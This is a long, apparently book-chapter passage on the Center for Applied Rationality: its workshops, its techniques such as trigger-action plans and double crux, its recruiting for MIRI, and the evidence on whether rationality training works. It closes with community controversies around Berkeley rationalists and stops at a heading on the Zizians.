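Yudkowsky came to regret that the Sequences taught a theory without ways to practise it. A reader can understand an essay about wishful thinking and still plan the next project wishfully. Many of the people he most wanted to reach also kept dismissing the danger from AI. According to a New York Times article quoted in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon volunteered in 2011 to find out how to overcome that problem. She had worked for the Institute since 2008.

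The Institute tried teaching in person, with a week-long "minicamp" in May and June 2011, a longer "boot camp" that summer, and three more minicamps in 2012. It also offered LessWrong readers prizes for exercises that would train particular mental skills. The project's legal body, set up in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation, became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) a year later. In a fundraising post for CFAR at the end of 2025, Salamon recalled that she took the work on "initially at Eliezer's suggestion". She wanted people who worried about AI to have a community where they felt less cut off from everyone around them.

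### Four and a half days in a house

About 25 guests arrive at a workshop on a Wednesday evening and leave on Sunday night or Monday morning. They usually share bedrooms in a large house with a dozen staff and volunteers. Each guest lists "bugs", things in their life they would like to fix, and works on them with techniques from the classes, often in pairs. From 2012 to 2020 the fee was $3,900. Guests could ask for their money back if they decided two weeks after returning home that the workshop had not been worth it.

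Salamon thinks people need about two days to get used to a houseful of strangers, which leaves two and a half days of the workshop for serious conversation. Many guests told her they had made their first new friends since college. She considers these friendships part of the training, because people are more willing to reconsider a career or a habit when they are among people who take the question seriously.

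### Trigger-action plans

CFAR's most basic technique attaches a small new action to something that already happens. It comes from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who called such plans implementation intentions. The chapter of CFAR's handbook called *Trigger-Action Planning* sets out four steps:

1. Choose a goal, such as getting more exercise.
2. Choose a trigger that will happen anyway and is hard to miss. Feeling the metal of the door handle at work is better than "going inside", which is vague.
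3. Choose an action that takes almost no effort, such as looking at the stairs.
4. Close your eyes and imagine the whole sequence ten times.

Early classes told people to take the stairs, but CFAR followed up and found that they had often trained themselves to feel guilty in the lift instead. A plan to just look at the stairs reminds them that they have a choice. If they look for two weeks and never climb, CFAR advises them to stop adjusting the plan and find out why they don't want to climb.

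The technique is based on the idea that much of human behaviour runs automatically. CFAR compares it to the habits of the Sphex wasp, which leaves a paralysed cricket outside her burrow while she checks inside. When the French entomologist Jean Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. One wasp did this forty times, while others stopped after a few rounds. People also follow automatic sequences of actions, and a plan can change one step or make them notice what they are doing.

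This technique has the best research behind it. A review of 94 studies with 8,461 participants found that people who made if-then plans did better than control groups by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one. But the review covered if-then plans in general, not CFAR's gentler version, and the plans work less well for people weakly committed to the goal.

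### The inner simulator

CFAR calls a person's intuitive sense of how things usually go the "inner simulator". It lets you catch a falling pen, or see that a friend is upset from the way they enter a room. Experience trains it more than explanations do, which is one reason to teach it with exercises rather than essays. In new situations, its intuitions can feel certain but be wrong. Drivers who skid on ice for the first time often brake hard, because braking has always stopped the car before.

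*Murphyjitsu*, named after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will, uses this intuition to test a plan. Someone who intends to run before work three times a week imagines getting a message from three months in the future saying that they gave up. If the message doesn't surprise them, they ask themselves what happened and take the first convincing answer. Perhaps their running clothes were always in the wash, so they buy a second set. Then they imagine that the plan failed anyway. This time the reason might be that they work late on Tuesdays and oversleep on Wednesdays, so they move the Wednesday run to Thursday. They repeat this until news of failure would shock them.

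Just asking what might go wrong seems to work badly. In one experiment, 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as poorly as possible. They estimated 48.6 days on average and took 55.5. Deborah Mitchell and two colleagues found in 1989 that people think of more plausible explanations for an outcome if they imagine it has already happened. The decision researcher Gary Klein uses this technique with companies and calls it a premortem.

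Nobody has formally tested the full procedure. It should work best for plans like running, where people have failed often enough to know the usual reasons. Someone founding an unusual company or trying to solve the alignment problem has much less experience, so their surprise is less informative.

### Goal factoring and resolve cycles

CFAR's *Goal Factoring* teaches people to ask what they want from their activities. They list everything an activity achieves, look for other ways to achieve each thing, and then imagine living with the new plan to see whether anything is missing. The same question can settle an argument between two shoppers over the last orange at a market, if one wants to eat it and the other needs only the peel for mulled wine.

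Michael "Valentine" Smith, a co-founder of CFAR, tried this when he was teaching and had too many papers to grade. Grading gave his students feedback and motivation, showed him whether his teaching worked, and made him look competent and caring. He imagined a button that would provide all this without any grading. He hesitated to press it, so he concluded that his list of benefits was incomplete and added to it. He considered paying someone else to grade, giving random grades, and making the course so hard that half the class would leave. Finally, he had students solve each problem in black pen, then showed them the answer and had them correct their work in red. They got feedback within minutes, and he had far less to grade.

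CFAR describes goal factoring as reductionism applied to actions. A person breaks down an action such as "grading" into what it does, much as Yudkowsky broke down a wing into particles. CFAR does not claim any particular psychological research as the source of the technique.

Resolve cycles are even simpler. For example, someone who has put off finding a dentist for a year sets a five-minute timer and tries to solve the problem completely, by ringing the nearest dentist and booking. If the dentist has no free appointments, they spend another five minutes listing things they could do in five minutes each, such as asking a friend for a recommendation or filling in another dentist's online form. They then spend five minutes on the most promising one.

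Kenzi Amodei of CFAR developed the technique while helping former guests with their problems. In *Resolve Cycles*, a handbook chapter that CFAR posted under the name CFAR!Duncan, the staff offered it with some embarrassment because it sounded like advice from somebody who didn't want to help. They suggested that a short time limit stops people worrying about wasted effort and lets them consider silly ideas, but said they had thought of these explanations afterwards and had not tested them. The most closely related research they cited found that professors wrote more when they wrote briefly every day.

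### Double crux

CFAR's best-known technique is for disagreements. Duncan Sabien, who was its curriculum director for much of his time there and wrote its handbook, explained it in an article for CFAR. Suppose two people disagree about a claim A, such as "middle school students should wear uniforms". They look for a second claim B that meets three conditions:

- They disagree about B as well.
- The person who believes A would give it up if B turned out to be false.
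- The person who rejects A would accept it if B turned out to be true.

B might be "uniforms reduce bullying". It is then a "double crux", and it is easier to investigate than A.

Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, illustrates it with a deliberately silly example in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*. Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea, Alex thinks more people should, and a third person guides their conversation through four steps.

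1. The facilitator asks Barbra for her reason and repeats it back to make sure they have understood. She thinks tea causes cancer.
2. The facilitator asks whether she would still object if it did not. She would not, so this is a crux for her.
3. The facilitator asks Alex whether tea causes cancer. Alex thinks that is crazy.
4. The facilitator asks whether Alex would change his mind if it did. He would, because he has always been opposed to cancer.

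They have found their double crux. They can now repeat the process with "tea causes cancer", asking what Barbra's belief in it depends on, until they reach something they can look up or test.

This counts as progress even before anybody has checked a fact, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two parents agree that uniforms are 90% likely to be a good idea if they reduce bullying and 20% likely if they don't. The mother thinks there is an 80% chance that they do, so her confidence in uniforms is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%. The father puts the chance at 20%, which gives him 34%. Their whole disagreement about uniforms comes from their disagreement about bullying. If a good study settled that question, they would both move to the same figure.

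Real disagreements are rarely this simple. Tyre usually sets aside at least four hours for one, and most of that time goes to dealing with defensiveness and working out what each person means. Someone who had practised with him found a double crux in a disagreement about whether advertising does more harm than good, but the crux was how harmful the harmful part was, which was nearly the original question. Sabien accepted that a person may have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough, so that no single reason is a crux.

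The theory also has a gap. In the handbook version of *Double Crux*, Sabien argued that if two moral and intelligent people disagree, they must have different underlying beliefs about the world. But the parents could agree exactly on how much bullying uniforms prevent and still disagree about whether this justifies telling children what to wear. They would then know what they disagree about, but no experiment would settle it.

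Sabien also recommended assuming good faith, and compared people to marbles drawn from a bag in which 70% are black. Someone who always guesses black will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses white for three marbles in ten will be right only 58% of the time. This reasoning is correct for marbles, where all wrong guesses are equally bad, but trusting a dishonest person can do much more harm than doubting an honest one.

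A reader of the handbook described another misuse of the method. Several people with no medical training searched their own beliefs for a crux to settle whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly, when they could have opened a textbook. Sabien called the method tentative and said that no one had formally studied it yet.

Still, it addresses a weakness in how people argue. Someone who is trying to win has a reason to hide the belief their case depends on, and their opponent wastes time attacking their other beliefs. John Salvatier, a colleague of Salamon's who wrote part of CFAR's 2025 fundraising post, thought even the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on the intelligence explosion fell short of a real conversation. He thought each man used the other to sharpen his own position, and neither spent much time just trying to understand.

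### General training or recruitment?

CFAR offered to help anyone think better, but it also found people to work on AI safety. In 2015 it ran a three-week summer programme for MIRI, which Open Philanthropy thought was relatively successful at recruiting staff. In 2018 CFAR and MIRI began running joint workshops for computer scientists, and held eight that year. According to a former staff member, the workshops were openly part of MIRI's hiring process. Yet about a quarter of the time went to Circling, a group practice in which people talk about their feelings toward one another. The staff member recalled that it could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with somebody and then quickly reject them in a meeting.

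Salamon made the second purpose explicit on 3 December 2016, when she announced that CFAR would now focus on AI safety. She argued that the field needed good collective thinking more than additional supporters. CFAR would therefore concentrate on AI researchers, effective altruists choosing careers, and people seriously interested in how thinking works. It would continue its general workshops, partly because it needed the income.

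Her slogan was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". The Brier score measures the accuracy of predictions, and she meant that CFAR would improve people's judgment rather than simply spread a message. A reader pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so boosting it would mean worse predictions.

Others had more serious objections. One feared that guests would feel more pressure to accept that AI safety was important and would be less likely to think it through. A recent guest said they had been willing to come partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. Zolayvar (2016) brought up the change on a discussion site, in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*. Salamon replied that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but added that she had not worked out how to say this clearly.

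The two purposes can fit together. If a field needs people who think for themselves, a course that pushes them toward a conclusion is self-defeating. But the teachers must be just as pleased when a participant thinks carefully about AI and decides to work on something else.

By Salamon's later account, CFAR often failed that test. In 2025 she wrote that she had been frightened about AI "all the time" and that she and others had judged guests too narrowly. They thought the guests most worth their attention were those who might do AI safety research, give money, or spread the community's culture. She was too tired to take much interest in people with skills the staff lacked. She also thought CFAR had tried to do something "to" its guests, many of whom had come wanting that.

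CFAR had little financial reason to behave differently. Most of its donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in other ways. Many workshop participants were effective altruists, who minded the fee less because they thought the workshop would help them do good. Open Philanthropy awarded CFAR about $3.6 million between 2016 and 2020, despite doubts about CFAR's management.

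About $1.2 million of this was for summer camps for gifted students. The main one, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), started at Berkeley in August 2012 as a free camp on mathematics and rationality for high-school students. It ran every summer until at least 2019. A European version became a separate organisation in 2019.

CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more from 2012 to 2020. It counts about 1,900 attendees at its longer programmes, including some people more than once. Attendees spread terms like "double crux" and "inner simulator" through the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and some moved to the Bay Area to work on AI.

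### The halt and the return

In February 2020 Open Philanthropy made its last grant to CFAR, $375,000 to cover about a year's costs. The pandemic then stopped large gatherings, and in June CFAR announced a sabbatical. Salamon had also come to think that getting many people to adopt the same views was often useless, and that both CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI had done too much of it. The staff were worn out. Many had worked more than sixty hours a week, and Salamon compared the strain on them to that on a travelling band.

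The break lasted about five years, apart from four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. In June 2025 one of the instructors offered to teach a few classes at a summer camp. Others joined in, and the classes grew into a small workshop, according to *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (Kingsley, 2025). Later that year CFAR announced two full-length pilot workshops, for November 2025 in California and January 2026 near Austin, Texas. CFAR asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, because it no longer wanted to seem like the one official source. After readers complained that this was ungrammatical, Salamon asked them to use "a" only when it was easy.

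About two-thirds of the teaching is the old material. The rest is meant to make people less inclined to impose tidy plans on their own minds without understanding them. One class takes the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that no central planner can collect all the useful knowledge scattered through an economy, and applies it to the parts of a mind. Guests also keep "surprise logs" of their own reactions. In an exercise called Questing, they take turns as the "hero", who works on anything they like for about ten minutes, and the "sidekick", who helps as directed. Guests in November rated Questing above every other activity. Salamon was relieved, because similar exercises had left many earlier guests feeling hurried or attacked.

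Instructors now work very part-time, so that their income and sense of purpose do not depend on CFAR. Guests pay between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on their income. Adjusted for inflation, even the top fee is lower than the $3,900 CFAR charged in 2012.

CFAR no longer asks for money by saying it helps with AI, and it has not yet shown that it can support itself without doing so. The November workshop lost about $28,400, though one with 25 guests paying full price would make a profit. At the end of 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and was seeking another $200,000. It could sell its house in Bodega Bay, California, which would fund a few more years. If the new approach cannot support itself, Salamon plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

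She expected to run about four workshops in 2026. When CFAR announced one for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area, the only workshops it mentioned having run since the relaunch were the two pilots.

### Sabien's warning

The sharpest criticism of the relaunch came from Sabien, who had left CFAR in 2019. In a comment on the announcement, he said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. Guests at such a workshop spend days examining their problems and trying out new ways of thinking, far from home and among instructors with higher status. He thought this made them vulnerable, and he did not trust some of the staff to look after them. He said he had seen staff put their own aims, often undisclosed, ahead of a guest's interests. In 2022 he had privately warned one staff member not to take part in anything like this again.

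Sabien thought that more than 95% of guests had no such trouble, which would mean that fewer than about 95 of the 1,900 did. He did not describe particular incidents and said he was being as specific as he could. Another reader replied that this left CFAR with an accusation it could never answer.

Salamon denied it. She said she had always felt a duty of care to guests, and had generally told people when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. The mistakes she had admitted to concerned pressure within the community to think alike, not dishonesty or neglect toward individuals. She did say she had hurt some people by probing parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure. Most of them were not ordinary workshop guests, and many were desperate to be useful to AI safety. She thought workshops were somewhat risky and had probably done some people subtle damage, but were good on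 the whole. She hoped to do less harm now that she no longer treated everything as an emergency. The former staff member who had found the hiring decisions callous knew of no case in which the recruitment workshops had exploited or mistreated anyone.

Salamon said that she and her colleagues paid most attention to the guests who could be useful to their cause, which is close to Sabien's complaint about their priorities. They disagree about whether this ever led staff to fail the people in their care, and outsiders cannot settle what happened to particular guests without the details. Salamon said she had since changed, but Sabien put little weight on this because he had heard such assurances from her before. In her fundraising post, she told potential donors about his objection and said that several old friends and former colleagues also doubted that CFAR should start again.

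## Whether the training makes people more rational: the evidence

Sabien and Salamon disagreed about whether workshops harmed a few of the guests. CFAR tried from the start to answer a separate question, whether the workshops made the rest more rational.

Training of this kind could succeed by making people better calibrated, reducing their mistakes on psychologists' tests of bias, or helping them make decisions that turn out better. The improvement should also last and carry over to problems the teachers never mentioned.

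In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. If it rains on eight of ten such days, the average is 0.16. Anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%.

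### "It's not that great"

Scott Alexander, a member of the movement, raised an early doubt in *Extreme Rationality* (2009), written within weeks of LessWrong's opening. He argued that members expected too much. He agreed that the ordinary good sense of an intelligent, scientifically literate person was very valuable, but questioned how much the techniques of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong added to it. They had cleared up his thinking, but he could name almost no practical benefit. When another member asked readers to list the practical benefits they had seen, only a handful did, though wishful thinking alone should have led more of them to report some.

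Alexander guessed that the correlation between these techniques and success in life was closer to 0.1 than to 1. If it were 0.1, someone better at them than 98% of people would, on average, be more successful than only about 58%. He thought a lack of willpower usually held people back, so better decisions would not help them much. He also thought most people already reason well about their own business, often without knowing how, just as a good pool player does not need calculus. He tallied his conscious decisions for a few days and found that he almost never used the special techniques to make them.

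The first reply listed mistakes that a more rational person could avoid, such as spending years training for a better-paid job without looking up what it pays, or risking death by driving too close to the car in front. These mistakes are serious, but avoiding most of those on the list takes only the ordinary good sense that Alexander had set aside, not Bayes' theorem. Ten years later, members were still arguing about whether rationalist self-improvement was real.

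Alexander's only data were his tally and a discussion thread. But his point about willpower anticipated the work of CFAR, which spent much of its time teaching people to carry out their plans.

### What the LessWrong surveys can show

Several of the community's surveys included a calibration question. One asked for the year Newton published his *Principia* and the probability that the answer was within 15 years of the truth. A single question is a poor test of calibration, because if many people have learned the same wrong date, they will all look overconfident, and an easy question would make the same people look underconfident.

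The 2012 survey also included some questions from research on bias. In one of them, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. In the original study by the psychologists Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, 14% got this right, compared with 46% of LessWrong's respondents.

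Dan Keys, CFAR's researcher, found that people with closer ties to LessWrong tended to do better on such questions, even after allowing for measures of intelligence. One would expect this result if the Sequences worked, but also if people who already think carefully enjoy long essays on the subject, or if regular readers had seen the puzzles before.

### The trial of 2012

Choosing at random who gets the training separates these explanations. CFAR's founders did this with some applicants to the 2012 minicamps, admitting 15 and keeping 17 as a control group. They surveyed both groups before the camps and a year later, and also asked each person's friends to rate that person.

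In a December 2013 fundraising post, CFAR reported that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen among people who had attended its camps. But they reported handling stress better (p = 0.002) and being more confident that they could solve problems (p = 0.007). The *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the camps had no effect.

Neither result is strong evidence. The groups were so small that the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the camp changed an average by about one standard deviation, and few short courses do that. The positive results came from a survey with many questions, so they could be due to chance. If a survey has 50 unrelated questions and the training does nothing, there is still about a 30% chance that at least one result will have a p-value of 0.007 or lower. The staff knew this, and said they had meant the trial to suggest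 what to test next. They had also interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and graded their reasoning, but the grades were too unreliable to use.

CFAR promised the details "soon", and said it would run another randomised trial if it could afford one. Neither seems to have appeared. When a member of the control group complained years later that the results were still missing, Keys agreed that leaving them unpublished had been a mistake. A donor, Benjamin Ross Hoffman, had also tried to fund better evidence. His blog post *CFAR* lists what the staff had agreed to do if enough people matched his pledge, including three online randomised experiments and one in person. CFAR later mentioned a small online experiment, but does not seem to have published that either.

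### The survey of 2014 and 2015

CFAR's largest study had no control group. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) compared what participants said about themselves shortly before a workshop with what they said about a year after it. Of 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. The table gives some of the changes, measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
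|---|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | yes |
| Finding new techniques that help | 0.34 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
| Useful conversations about one's own faults and plans | 0.02 | no |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | no |

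A change of 0.36 would take an average guest to a level that only about 36% of guests had exceeded before the workshop. If the workshop caused that change, it is a worthwhile gain for four days.

A study like this can show that people changed but not why, so Keys tested several other explanations. People who did not reply might have benefited less, so he followed up with participants from the last two workshops until 88% had answered. On average, they had improved as much as everyone else. He also considered whether young adults would have improved anyway. Most of these traits hardly change during people's twenties, and conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year. Participants who answered after 15 months had also improved no more than those who answered after six.

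He said less about the possibility that people sign up when their lives are going badly and would have recovered without help. He asked five colleagues whether guests tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Their answers averaged near the middle, but they were guesses. Many guests had booked months ahead, which gave them some time to recover before the first survey, though perhaps not enough.

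Self-reports are also a problem because the biggest gains were on questions where the workshop had taught participants which answer was the good one. Of the four items in the top row of the table, CFAR taught "planning for obstacles" most directly, and it rose the most. Keys himself advised giving less weight to that item and to the question about emotions. Income and hours, which are harder to misjudge in one's own favor, did not change, although a year may be too short for better decisions to affect pay. Keys had also asked two friends of each participant for their opinion, which would have been a useful check, but no report of their answers seems to have followed.

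The study found almost no evidence that the workshop made people's thinking more or less accurate. Keys included tests of calibration, of anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate) and of framing (the effect of how a question is put). Participants showed no significant bias on any of these tests before the workshop, so the tests could not show a reduction afterwards. On the puzzle about Anne, 34% of those asked beforehand and 43% of those asked afterwards answered correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

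Keys said that a control group would have meant finding people who wanted to come and keeping them away for a year. Nuño Sempere, who helped with CFAR's European summer camp, was not satisfied. In *On an RCT for ESPR* he cited teaching slides from a poverty research centre at MIT, which showed that weaker methods could make a programme look harmful, or four or five times as effective as a randomised trial did. He suggested admitting people at random to either one year's camp or the next, and using those waiting as the control group.

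CFAR could have run a waiting-list trial of its main workshops. A trial with a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations needs about 200 people, half of them on the waiting list, and around 1,900 people attended CFAR's longer programmes in eight years. Detecting an effect of 0.2, about the size of the change in happiness, would have required nearly 800 people, which was probably not feasible.

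### Counting changed careers

CFAR then turned its attention to what its participants did for the world. In *Metrics and Milestones*, part of a proposal to Open Philanthropy, CFAR committed to developing measures within six months of a grant and publishing them within a year. The document listed participants' satisfaction, altruistic plans and personal effectiveness, as well as CFAR's own reputation and efficiency, but not the accuracy of participants' beliefs.

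CFAR (2017) reported that 159 of its 894 alumni, or 18%, could now expect to do more good because of CFAR. Staff read each person's survey answers and judged whether their current path was valuable, whether it was much better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. Giving an extra $5,000 to effective charities could be enough to count. About half the alumni had not answered, so the true number might be higher. But people who liked CFAR were probably more willing to reply and to give it credit.

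Staff also interviewed some of the most successful alumni and wrote profiles of 22. Twelve of these were working on AI safety. CFAR may well have helped them, but all twelve had known about the subject before their workshop, and eight had already had a major interest in it.

The bigger problem is that this measure counts people who moved towards work CFAR approved of, whether or not they reasoned well in deciding to. A course that persuaded people to work on AI safety without improving their reasoning would score highly.

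Salamon later wrote in *Comment reply* that classes had survived mainly because the staff believed in them and guests liked them and seemed changed by them, and too rarely because they helped anyone solve a hard problem in the outside world. Her example was "internal double crux", a conversation between the part of a person that accepts a claim and the part that doubts it. She had designed it to improve thinking, but she gave it a prominent place largely because it often persuaded people to take the danger from AI seriously. One man who had burnt out working on AI safety did the exercise with her, went happily back to the work, and burnt out again about a year later. After several such cases, she suspected that people were using the technique to talk themselves into things.

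These few stories can't establish how often the technique did harm, but they show why a participant's happiness and new plans are weak evidence of better thinking. In its account of the November 2025 workshop, CFAR again relied on exit surveys and the instructors' impressions.

### Trials by outside researchers

Psychologists with no connection to CFAR have tested several similar lessons against control groups, with fairly encouraging results.

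Carey Morewedge and colleagues, in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), had people play a computer game or watch a video about particular biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already thinks. A single session with a game reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by about 19% at both times. People also improved on kinds of problem that the training had not covered.

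People in these studies still knew they were being tested. In a 2019 follow-up, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge gave the confirmation-bias training to 290 graduate students. The students also had to solve a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without being told that it was connected to the training. Their timetable determined whether they did the case before or after the training. Students who had already been trained were 29% less likely to choose the worse answer, the one that fitted their first impression. However, the timetable did not assign students at random, and a case study is only somewhat closer to a real decision than the earlier tests were.

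The most relevant experiment for the Sequences is probably the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a leader would fall by a given date. The organisers randomly chose some of them for less than an hour of training, which included starting from how often similar events happen and averaging several estimates. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's in each of four years. That would lower a score of 0.16 to about 0.15 or 0.14.

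The gain is modest, but it is in accuracy about the real world, and it came from less than an hour's work with advice much like Yudkowsky's. The forecasters also found out within months whether they had been right. A review of trials with students, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, also suggests that such gains are modest. On average, teaching students about biases improved their results by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

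If-then plans have the longest record, with the average effect of 0.65 already mentioned. A larger review by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues in 2024 covered 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. The plans do not always work for habits. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked a random subset of 877 gym members to choose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks, and these members went no more often than the others. This might be because a timetable lacks the precise trigger and tiny action that CFAR recommends, but nobody has tested whether CFAR's version does better.

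### Does it carry over?

Psychologists have long known that people often fail to apply a lesson outside the setting where they learned it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in the early 1980s with a medical puzzle. A doctor has rays that can destroy a tumour, but a beam strong enough to do so will also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim many weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About one person in ten found it without help. Others first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads, and about three in ten solved the puzzle. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about three-quarters solved it.

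Most of these readers therefore knew the idea they needed but did not notice that it applied. A workshop participant may have the same problem a month later, when no instructor is there to suggest a technique. CFAR's practice of tying an action to a specific trigger is a sensible response, since the trigger is supposed to serve as the reminder.

Research on training general mental abilities is more discouraging. Reviews by Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues found that chess, music and memory training do little to improve unrelated abilities when the control group does something equally engaging. Rules of reasoning seem to transfer better. In a 1986 study, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett telephoned students on a statistics course, pretending to conduct a survey about sport. Students called at the end of the course used statistical ideas in their answers more often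 than those called at the beginning. So teaching people a rule, with examples from many different settings, may be more promising than trying to improve their general mental abilities.

### Help from AI

Another way to improve judgment is to give people a better adviser. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with help from a language model. People with one of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. One of the advanced assistants improved accuracy even though the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. One unusual question strongly affected the results.

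The gain looks larger than that from the Good Judgment Project's training, but the questions were different, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The experiment also tested people only while they had the assistant, and did not show that they would still forecast better without it. This matters a good deal to a movement that wanted people to judge for themselves whether to trust AI, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants a good forecast.

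### How far each part has support

| Part of the programme | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| If-then plans | Many controlled trials of the psychologists' version, with mixed results for habits; none of CFAR's own |
| Probability and forecasting | A large randomised test of similar advice, with a small gain in accuracy |
| Lessons about particular biases | Controlled trials of games and videos, with effects lasting at least two months |
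| CFAR's workshops as a whole | One very small randomised trial, and guests' reports about themselves |
| Reading the Sequences | Correlations in surveys of people who chose to read them |
| Goal factoring, resolve cycles and double crux | Opinions of guests and instructors |

Controlled studies support short lessons on narrow skills, mostly where people could soon find out whether they had been right. Yudkowsky started teaching rationality because he wanted people to judge a danger that nobody had yet seen, and no trial has tested whether any of this training improves judgment on such a question. CFAR could run a cheap partial test by asking workshop participants and people on a waiting list to forecast developments in AI over the next year, and comparing their Brier scores.

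## 2010 to 2026: harm, insularity and the charge of being a cult

Most LessWrong readers only read the site, but from about 2010 a smaller number moved to Berkeley to live near one another. They rented large houses together, took jobs at MIRI, CFAR or a related charity, and often dated people they had met through the same friends. Many were polyamorous, with several partners who knew about each other. A few donors, including Open Philanthropy and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supplied much of the charities' money.

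Open Philanthropy disclosed one set of these ties itself when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It reported that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, also advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Nobody has shown that these ties affected the grant, and such ties are common in small fields, but they make it hard to find a neutral person when one is needed.

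Someone with a bad boss can usually complain to friends who have never met him. In Berkeley, the boss might be a housemate's partner, and the friends might depend on the same donor. A person who made a complaint could therefore lose a job, a home and a social life together, and whoever investigated it would probably know both sides. The same closeness also helped people in trouble, who had friends nearby, and let organisers keep anyone they judged dangerous out of many events at once.

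### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

In October 2021 a former member of Leverage Research, a Bay Area group that studied psychology and whose members often lived together, published a long account of how her time there had harmed her. A few days later Jessica Taylor, who was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote on LessWrong that she recognised much of it.

Taylor had suffered a psychotic breakdown in 2017 and gone into hospital. During the breakdown she believed that she was evil and had done terrible damage to the world. She thought her surroundings had contributed. People at MIRI expected that AI might soon kill everyone, and they kept some research secret even from colleagues for fear of hastening this, so someone who took all that seriously already half believed that one of their own thoughts could end the world.

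Several people who had worked at MIRI or CFAR replied that they did not recognise the place she described, and that the comparison with Leverage was unfair. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, put more of the blame on a circle of dissidents she had belonged to, some of whom used psychedelic drugs and hard personal questioning to free themselves from conventional thinking. He softened this claim after talking to the man he had placed at the centre of the circle, who disagreed with it. Both agreed that one part of the community had seen a cluster of related breakdowns around 2017.

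It is hard to learn much from such a cluster. Doctors see about 27 new cases of psychosis a year for every 100,000 people, and the rate is perhaps double that among young adults. A community of 1,000 young adults should therefore have roughly two or three cases in five years, even if nobody is at fault. Several cases in one group of friends within about a year are far more than chance would suggest, unless people noticed the cases first and then defined the group around them. Friends who share an employer may also have drug use, poor sleep and a history of mental illness in common. Taylor's account is good evidence of what MIRI was like for her, but much weaker evidence of what caused her breakdown.

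### Sexual misconduct

In March 2023 Ellen Huet reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that several women from the rationalist and effective altruist communities had described harassment and abuse, and said that others had played down their complaints. A month earlier seven women had told Time magazine about misconduct in effective altruism, ranging from harassment to assault. Huet thought a movement that admires extremes, such as pursuing truth regardless of the consequences, can protect people who behave badly.

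Members replying on LessWrong pointed out that organisers had already banned some of the men concerned. Some also asked whether misconduct was more common among rationalists than among other young people in the Bay Area. Interviews cannot show whether it was, because journalists look for people with something to report and many victims never tell anyone.

The question is also ambiguous in a community with so many men. If 4% of the men in a group of 100 people each harass two women a year, a group with 50 men and 50 women has two harassers and four incidents, or 0.08 per woman. A group with 75 men and 25 women, which is closer to LessWrong's surveys, has three harassers and six incidents, or 0.24 per woman. Each woman's risk is three times as high, although the men are no more likely to harass anyone. Members could therefore be right that their men were no worse than others even if women were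 right that the community was a worse place to be.

### The Zizians

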